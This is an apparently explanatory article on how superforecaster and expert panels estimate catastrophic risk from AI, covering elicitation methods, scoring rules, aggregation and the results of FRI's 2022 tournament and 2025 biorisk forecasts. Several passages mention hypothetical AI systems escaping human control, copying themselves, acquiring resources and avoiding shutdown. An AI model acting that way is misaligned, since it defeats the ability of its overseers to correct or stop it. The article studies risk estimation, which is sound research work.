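# Superforecaster and expert panels as independent estimators of catastrophic risk from AI

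## How a forecasting panel produces a probability

A forecasting panel is a group of people who each estimate the probability of the same event under a fixed procedure. An organiser then combines their estimates into one figure. Risk analysts have used panels since the 1950s for quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance of a rare accident at a nuclear plant. Since 2022, researchers have also asked panels how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone start an epidemic or by escaping human control.

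AI developers make such estimates themselves, but they have a stake in the answer because a high figure can delay a product's release and a low one can justify it. Clinical researchers face a similar conflict when they ask doctors to predict how patients in a trial will fare. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to recruit impartial experts who have no part in the trial.

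Outside forecasters don't share the developer's interests, but they have no better record of past catastrophes to work from. Analysts can estimate the risk of familiar dangers by counting past cases. For example, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the yearly risk of death in the United States as 1 in 8 million for floods and 1 in 9 million for earthquakes. This method can't be used for an event that has never happened, and harm from AI comes close to that. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, found so little data on it that they turned to expert judgement, as the nuclear power industry does.

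A panel's probability for an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, not a frequency. Some writers, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, doubted that a unique event has a probability. Others reply that every event is unique in some respect, and that a frequency exists only once someone has chosen a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to compare.

The usual alternative to a number is a phrase, and people interpret the same phrase differently. Mellers and colleagues recount how the US joint chiefs of staff in 1961 put the odds of a successful invasion of Cuba at about 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy reportedly thought the phrase meant better odds. Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs panels on catastrophic risk.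 He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that people who debate AI policy assume the risks are large enough to matter but rarely state the figure they start from. Published probabilities give them something definite to dispute, even if the probabilities are wrong.

### Who sits on a panel

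Organisers recruit two main types of panellist, superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, which reward accuracy under a published scoring rule. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of a relevant subject, such as AI, biosecurity or cybersecurity.

The term superforecaster comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave the project probabilities on matters such as wars, elections and oil prices. At the end of each year the project put the most accurate 2% in teams together. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that these people did not fall back towards the average as lucky gamblers do, although some experts whom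 the project consulted had expected them to. In the second year, five teams of 12 superforecasters beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year. The better forecasters scored higher than other volunteers on tests of reasoning and of willingness to consider contrary evidence. The strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often a person revised a forecast.

The case for superforecasters is that their judgement has been checked against events, while that of specialists seldom has. An earlier study by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and co-founder of the project, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. It found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because they took part anonymously and had no contest to win. But *Who to Trust?* (Hemming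 and Burgman, 2018), a paper on ecology, reports that years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings show no correlation with performance on uncertain questions.

Superforecasters earned their record of accuracy mostly on geopolitical and economic questions with answers due within months or a few years. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, notes that there is little evidence that this accuracy carries over to technical subjects such as AI, to forecasts decades ahead or to events unlike any in the record. A generalist may also not know how a virologist would make a pathogen more transmissible, or which obstacles are serious.

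Domain experts know their subject, which may matter more than skill with probabilities when a question is about mechanisms. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, expect specialists to be better at picking early warning signs of a disaster, but also to predict too many events that fit their own theories. Self-selection adds to the problem. Jiang and colleagues warn that experts who are eager to join a panel may hold stronger opinions than those who decline, and a person who already thinks a technology is dangerous has more reason to make a career of studying its dangers. Many panels on AI therefore include both domain experts and superforecasters and report their forecasts separately. Karger and colleagues see about a 50% chance that a mixed team forecasts better than a team of one type.

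### What a panellist does

Elicitation is the structured collection of numerical judgements from people. Most elicitation on AI risk uses the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol or a forecasting tournament. These methods differ in whether panellists talk to one another and in what they gain from being right.

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a typical study. Panellists first receive a briefing that sets out the problem, the evidence and the exact quantities to estimate. Each panellist works alone and sends back a figure or a range for each quantity, with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the panel agrees, where it disagrees and why some panellists gave unusually high or low figures. The panellists then submit revised estimates. The rounds continue until the answers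 converge or the panel reaches a number of rounds fixed in advance. In the classic form, the panellists never meet and don't know who made each argument or how senior that person is.

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi in which the panellists do talk. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Organisers usually recruit 10 to 20 experts and send them a dossier of evidence. In the investigation stage each expert answers four questions about every quantity, privately:

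1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the extremes before their best estimate because those who start with a best estimate tend to stay close to it and give too narrow a range. Starting with the extremes makes them think about how the answer could be unexpectedly low or high. Jiang and colleagues suggest asking a practice question first, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow.

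The facilitator then shows the group an anonymous chart of everyone's estimates and asks why they differ. Often the experts have read the question differently, or one knows of evidence the others missed. The facilitator also has to stop the most forceful speakers from taking over. After the discussion, each expert answers the four questions again in private, and an analyst combines these second answers with a formula. The discussion serves to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree for the panel to produce a result.

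*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop on whether AI would help criminals write malicious software. The experts had fifteen minutes for each of five questions: seven and a half to read the material and enter a first estimate, five to compare and discuss, and two and a half to revise. Two experts misread the question, and the organisers excluded their answers after speaking to them.

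In a forecasting tournament, panellists compete to forecast the answers to questions that have a closing date and an unambiguous answer. For example, IARPA released a question in September 2011 about who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Participants look for similar past cases, read the news and enter a probability, which they can change on any day until the question closes. Scores are averaged over the days a question is open, so a person who reaches the right answer early does better than one who reaches it the night before it closes. The Good Judgment Project taught some of its volunteers, in a short course, to consider several reference classes before the details of the case and to average multiple estimates from polls or models. It also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams that shared information. Tournaments on catastrophic risk have added written arguments,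 with prizes for good ones, so that readers can see the reasons behind a forecast.

### What a score can measure

A question resolves when its true answer is known, and the organisers can then score the forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Mellers and colleagues use the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave this a 40% chance scores (0.40 − 0)², or 0.16, because Assad was still in office. If Assad had lost the presidency, the score would have been (0.40 − 1)², or 0.36. Some versions add the same term for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score without changing the rankings.

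The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A single question is weak evidence of skill, because an outcome with a 40% chance often occurs. Over hundreds of questions, though, events that a good forecaster gives a 40% chance should happen about 40% of the time, while a bad forecaster's probabilities will differ noticeably from how often the events happen.

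Scoring forecasts against outcomes does not work for human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it has not happened by 2100, that outcome will be about as consistent with a forecast of 0.01% as with one of 1%, and will be only weak evidence against one of 10%. Forecasters also learn from their scores, which they cannot do when a question takes 75 years to resolve. Global catastrophes short of extinction pose nearly the same problem, because they are too rare for anyone to build a track record of forecasting them.

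The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a 0.01% chance, another gives it 1%, and the event occurs, their scores are 0.9998 and 0.9801, almost the same, even though the second forecaster thought it a hundred times more likely. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same two forecasters would score −9.2 and −4.6. A forecaster who had called the event impossible would score minus infinity, and no later forecasts could make up for it.

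Even a better formula needs known outcomes, so Karger and colleagues propose a substitute called reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. Each team can then learn within days how well it predicted the other's forecast, even for a question about 2050. If participants cannot collude and expect the others to think carefully, their best strategy is to work out what a careful person would conclude, which should match their own honest estimate. FRI used a version of this method in its 2022 tournament for all questions with dates after 2030.

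Reciprocal scoring rewards effort, but it measures agreement, so two teams that share a mistake both score well. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at it are also more accurate on short-range questions, but says that nobody knows whether this extends to long-range ones. People in a small social circle who have often discussed the subject may also predict one another's answers well without being more accurate.

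Organisers can also check forecasts for consistency. A forecaster who gives war a lower probability within three years than within one has made an error, whether or not war occurs. Such errors are common with tiny probabilities, which people tend to exaggerate when a question draws attention to them and ignore otherwise. Karger, FRI's research director, acknowledged in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

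### Combining the answers

The organiser now has to combine the panel members' estimates into one. The group can settle on a figure by discussion, which researchers call behavioural aggregation, or an analyst can apply a formula. Most panels on AI risk use a formula. Pooling helps because individual errors partly cancel. Hemming and Burgman report that a pooled judgement from a diverse group usually beats the median member and sometimes beats the best one. Errors cancel only if they differ from person to person, so pooling won't remove an error that every member picked up from the same misleading document.

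The formula used to combine panellists' forecasts makes little difference for events they consider fairly likely, but for rare events it can matter more than the choice of panellists. Suppose five people put the probability of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%.

Suppose five forecasters give probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is the middle value, 0.3%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 11.41% ÷ 5, or about 2.3%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives roughly 0.0001, 0.001, 0.003, 0.0101 and 0.111. The fifth root of their product is about 0.0032, which converts back to a probability of 0.0032/1.0032, or about 0.32%. The mean is about seven times as high as the other two figures, although all three are calculated from the same forecasts.

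Changing one answer at a time shows where the gap comes from.

| Rule | Original five forecasts | Highest forecast raised from 10% to 50% | Lowest forecast cut from 0.01% to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2.3% | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | 0.49% | 0.13% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried person's forecast, which is a defect if that person is careless but a merit if they have noticed something the others missed. A reader who thought each of the five equally likely to have the right figure would have to accept the mean, 2.3%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, which protects it from typing errors and cranks but also discards whatever a well-informed minority knows. The geometric mean of odds treats a tenfold disagreement the same way at either end of the scale, so it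 responds to very low forecasts that hardly affect the mean. A single forecast of zero would make it zero.

Panels combine individual forecasts in different ways. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean, which is standard in much expert elicitation, and mention the median as an alternative. FRI reports medians for its 2022 tournament. IDEA studies often average experts' lowest, best and highest values separately. The Good Judgment Project won its tournaments with a version of the geometric mean of odds that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. This method improved accuracy by about 35% over a plain average, while training and teamwork each improved it by roughly 10%.

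The project also raised its pooled odds to a power, which it estimated from past questions. A power above 1 moves the probability closer to 0 or 100%, whichever is nearer. The rationale is that each forecaster holds only part of the group's information, so an average is too close to 50%. With a power of 1.5, the 0.32% in the example would fall to about 0.02%. The project could check that such an adjustment helped on geopolitical questions. For extinction there are no past questions from which to estimate the power. An analyst who applied a power of 1.5 because it worked for questions about elections and oil prices would cut the risk estimate by a factor of about 17, with no way to check that this made it more accurate.

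### Absolute, baseline, marginal and conditional risk

Two panels can also report different figures because they estimated different things. Absolute risk is the probability that an event will happen by a given date, in the world as the panellist expects it to be. The estimate therefore depends on both the date and the definition of the event. FRI's 2022 tournament defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Other studies use different thresholds.

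Baseline risk is the risk without the AI capability in question, and marginal risk is the risk that the capability adds. If the chance of some type of attack in a given year is 2% without AI models and 3% with them, the baseline is 2% and the marginal risk is one percentage point. A report could also describe this as a 50% increase, which sounds worse. Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with access to an AI model. It can add to marginal risk but is not the same thing, since a model may make attackers more capable without leading more of them to attack. Murray and colleagues point out that scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control have no baseline in the usual sense. These scenarios could not happen without the AI, so all of their risk is marginal.

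A conditional forecast estimates how likely an event is if something else is true. In the workshop on malicious software, the organisers gave the experts a baseline 25% chance that a criminal group would succeed without AI. They then asked what the chance would be if the group had access to an AI model and a named hacking exercise were the hardest the model could solve. The experts also had to assume that the group had already completed the earlier steps of its attack. Each assumption makes the question easier to answer but makes the answer less useful as an estimate of absolute risk.

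To convert conditional forecasts into an absolute risk, an analyst also needs the probability of the condition. Suppose a panel gives a disaster a 4% chance if AI passes a certain test by 2030 and a 0.5% chance if it does not, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a pass. The absolute risk is 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 0.5%, or about 1.4%. Quoting the 4% alone would overstate the panel's estimate almost threefold. The gap between 4% and 0.5% is not necessarily the risk added by the capability itself, because a world in which AI passes the test may differ in other ways, such as having more investment and fiercer competition between countries.

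Panels also choose different periods, and a forecast for 2100 is hard to compare with one for next year. If *P* is the cumulative probability over *n* years and the risk is the same in every year, the yearly probability is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). This is because the chance of getting through all *n* years is 1 − *P*, and the *n*th root of that is the chance of getting through one. For example, a house with a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years has a 0.74 chance of not flooding. The thirtieth root of 0.74 is about 0.99, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Dividing 26% by 30 would give 0.87%, which is slightly too low because it ignores the possibility of more than one flood. For cumulative risks of a few per cent or less, the two methods give almost the same result. The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes a constant risk. If panellists expect the danger to grow as AI improves,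 the converted figure will be too high for the first years and too low for the last.

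## The 2022 tournament between superforecasters and domain experts

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) online from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts in several fields. Both groups answered the same questions, estimating the probability of a global catastrophe and of human extinction from AI, nuclear war and other causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

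Karger and Tetlock applied for the grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity. Many people quoted the table, although it was one person's judgement on several fields in which he was not a specialist. Karger looked for something broader and, as he told Rodriguez and Harris, found a survey that people had filled in quickly at a conference and a few reports from think tanks. Their definitions of harm from AI ranged from people being annoyed by it to human extinction. The XPT's organisers therefore spent about six months writing definitions, and the one for a catastrophe caused by AI ran to three pages.

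To find experts, FRI approached people at universities, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The tournament had more questions about AI than about any other subject, so FRI took more AI experts. FRI moved questions about catastrophes from engineered and natural pathogens to a separate survey after the tournament because, according to Hadshar, its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

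### Four stages and three kinds of prize

In the first stage, participants forecast alone. The organisers then formed separate teams of superforecasters and experts, who discussed the questions within their teams and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued and revised again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Because the first forecasts were private, the organisers could later measure how far discussion had moved people.

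Every participant had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each also received a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. Participants gave written reasons for their forecasts and wrote more than five million words in total.

The organisers offered money for persuading others as well as for accurate forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, FRI set aside part of its grant to pay bonuses under a proper scoring rule once the answers were known. For the questions about 2050 and 2100, it used reciprocal scoring, because a promise of $10 at the end of the century would not motivate forecasters.

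### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why paying forecasters to predict another group's median might produce honest answers. In its example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They would say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling.

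Anna, Bob and Charlie could all win by giving the same answer, whether 0 or 100 million. None of them would then gain by doing more work, because a different answer would lose the prize. The scheme therefore works only if at least one forecaster, say Anna, always does the work and the others know that such a person is taking part. Bob and Charlie can then match her only by doing the modelling too. Everyone must also believe that careful people will arrive at the same answer. In practice the organisers use a gentler rule, under which the prize shrinks with the squared distance between a person's forecast and the other team's median.

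A forecaster has a reason to leave out private information, such as an important article in a little-known language, if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This calculation works for a fact that anyone might come across, but much less well for specialist knowledge, which a whole team of generalists may lack.

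The same paper tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known answers. It randomly divided about 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One had no incentive to be accurate, one earned money for accuracy under an ordinary scoring rule, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the questions resolved soon, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra effort helps with a question about 2100.

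In the XPT, each participant gave three numbers for each long-range risk: a personal estimate, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer and a prediction of the experts' answer. Only the two predictions could earn a reciprocal-scoring prize. FRI's headline figures are medians of the personal estimates, which carried no direct financial reward. Hadshar lists the incentives as an advantage of the XPT over ordinary surveys, but they support the published medians only indirectly, by making participants think harder about their own estimates.

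### What the two groups forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI, measured in percentage points. The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports for 88 superforecasters and about 30 experts on AI.

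| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Population falls below 5,000 | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The expert medians come from small samples. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so recruiting a few different experts could have changed the median noticeably.

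The experts' probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, about 37 times by 2050 and about 8 times by 2100, but the difference in percentage points grows from 0.02 to 2.6. Karger thinks the ratio matters more for a cost-benefit analysis, where an eightfold difference in probability makes an eightfold difference in expected losses. The absolute level matters more to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed limit. If that limit were 5%, the superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be acceptable and the experts' would not.

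The answers on natural causes of extinction, such as asteroid strikes, count against one possible explanation, that specialists overestimate every small risk. Both groups could draw on millions of years of evidence about asteroid strikes, and both put the risk from natural causes at about 0.004% by 2100. Nuclear war has no comparable record, and experts on the subject put the chance that it causes extinction at about 0.5%, while superforecasters put it at 0.07%, a ratio close to the one for AI.

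The two groups disagreed much less about how fast AI would improve than about how it would affect the world. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

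In their written arguments, the more worried participants said that AI might improve itself very quickly, that research on making it safe was falling behind, and that people would hand critical systems over to AI because it ran them more efficiently. The less worried expected regulators to step in and AI itself to help with safety. They also doubted that anything could kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. This argument applies much more to extinction than to the death of 10% of humanity, which may be why the ratio between the groups' estimates is larger for extinction.

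After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or would have transformed the economy to a similar degree. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The first figure in each pair comes from the tournament and covers extinction caused by AI, while the later question asked about human extinction without specifying a cause. The assumption narrowed the ratio between the groups' medians only from about nine to six, which suggests that they did not disagree mainly about when such systems would arrive.

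The two groups agreed more on what to do. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when FRI asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending money on these risks.

For other purposes, the choice of group can change the conclusion. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Matt Clancy (2023) used the XPT as the best available source on future biological catastrophes, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. In such cases, Karger advises doing the calculation with both sets of forecasts and treating the conclusion as uncertain if it changes. He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between them, since both groups could be too high or too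 low. In a separate survey of the public, for example, changing how FRI asked the question lowered the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by several orders of magnitude.

### Why months of argument changed so little

In the private first forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, almost entirely because the experts' median fell, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

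Even this modest movement may not have come from persuasion. Karger points out that AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time, which may have reassured some experts. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on FRI's announcement. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger suspects that those who left would not have changed their forecasts much, but he calls the dropout rate a big problem for measuring changes in belief.

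The format probably made persuasion harder. Participants argued in writing on a website, with no calls and nobody to guide the discussion. One participant who replied to the announcement recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. He also recalled that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, but others reminded him of "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some exchanges, an expert cited Ord's estimate, a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and neither made any progress after that. Some participants did change their minds when another person pointed out a fact they had overlooked.

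*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. If the participants had weighed each new argument as probability theory recommends, four months of discussion should have changed their forecasts. The article suggests that they instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions because the outcome was less likely to embarrass them. In support, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

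The first of these findings has an innocent explanation, since a person who expects the danger to come from systems far more capable than today's would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for overestimating other people's concern. But superforecasters faced no more risk of embarrassment over their 2100 forecasts than the experts did, so the same mechanism could have kept their estimates too low.

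Some of the disagreement may be about risk in general rather than AI. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and disease. They might be pessimists, or they might expect advances in AI to make the other dangers worse. Karger suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is, and an argument about AI is unlikely to change that.

FRI tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with a smaller group that concentrated on AI. Its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about AI. This time they had video calls as well as written debate, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but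 the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had only moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Both groups thought it very likely (90% and 88%) that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances (30% and 40%) of a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. They differed mostly over how soon AI would have these effects. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in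 2450.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, counting each date as a separate question. FRI compared the forecasts with the outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Overall, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

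Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results that occurred on three written tests for language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
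|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, because AI improved faster than either group expected and this affected all of them. They are better treated as one or two pieces of evidence than as four, so multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, overstates the experts' advantage. The results are still evidence that the experts were better at forecasting the speed of AI progress, one of the things a forecast of AI risk depends on.

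Climate technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than both groups had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. On both subjects the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate, where it was slow. The same pattern would appear if specialists generally expected rapid progress in their own field, so the AI results alone don't prove that the experts understood more.

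Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat assuming no change, but no evidence that it beat extending the trend. This is a problem for regulators because an unprecedented catastrophe is a break in the trend, and these questions provide little evidence that a panel can predict one.

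The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so short-range accuracy didn't show whose long-range estimates to trust, although FRI had hoped it would. Karger had half expected this a year earlier, when he noticed that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made similar short-range forecasts. Because the two groups' forecasts for 2024 were so similar, the results couldn't show which group was right about 2100.

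The participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measured how well they predicted other people's answers, were less worried than average. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of experts gave 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all experts. But that top fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers.

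More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Were these the right experts?

The most common objection to the expert figures is that the experts were not typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and the movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Karger concedes that the experts were also younger than most people would expect experts to be, and that they were a convenience sample of people willing to join a four-month project. A commenter on FRI's announcement added that entering a forecasting tournament is an odd use of time for a working scientist, though a normal hobby for a superforecaster. The scientists who agree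 to take part may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world.

A later survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests that this kind of selection matters. It found that many skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about the main concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. A panel that recruits people with an interest in catastrophic risk will therefore tend to produce higher estimates than one that recruits from machine learning as a whole. The survey doesn't settle whether those higher estimates are wrong, because it was taken at one moment and can't show whether knowledge made people worried or worry led them to study the subject.

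Karger replies that the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier surveys of experts. This is reassuring only if the earlier surveys didn't have the same problem. He also thinks selection worked in both directions. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Nobody knows how large these effects are. He would prefer to sample from a defined population, as the research group AI Impacts does when it surveys people who have published computer science papers.

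### Did the superforecasters know enough about AI?

The objection to the superforecasters is that they knew too little about AI for their opinions to count. Karger accepts that specialists may deserve more weight when a field is changing so fast that only people working at the frontier understand it. The four AI results support the objection, especially the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave AI of winning gold at the Olympiad. So do the forecasts of the cost of the largest training run. Superforecasters expected it to reach $35 million by 2024 and experts expected $65 million, but Karger said in 2024 that both figures looked too low.

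If ignorance were the main reason for the low estimates of risk, learning more should have raised them. The 2023 project is the best test of this so far, and 80 hours of reading, debate and calls with experts barely changed the sceptics' estimates. However, FRI had picked those sceptics because their estimates were already very low, so the result shows that a well-informed person can remain sceptical, but not that a typical superforecaster would. The sceptics also said that they would respond more to demonstrations than to theory. They expected to raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1% if testers found an AI that could copy itself and resist being shut down, and they gave that finding about a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

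## The 2025 forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a new panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how particular demonstrations of AI's abilities in biology would change their estimates of epidemic risk. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, released in July 2025, reports their answers. LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

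Each panellist estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that LLMs had reached a stated level of performance. The median expert gave 0.3% with no assumption about LLMs, and 1.5% if an LLM matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. In 2022, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 had been eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups may have agreed more this time because the question was narrower. It concerned one type of event about three years away, and everyone had to make the same assumption about what AI could do, which left less room to disagree about the speed of progress.

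### Who took part and how far they disagreed

FRI recruited its experts from faculty at leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank staff. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. Most (78%) had a doctorate.

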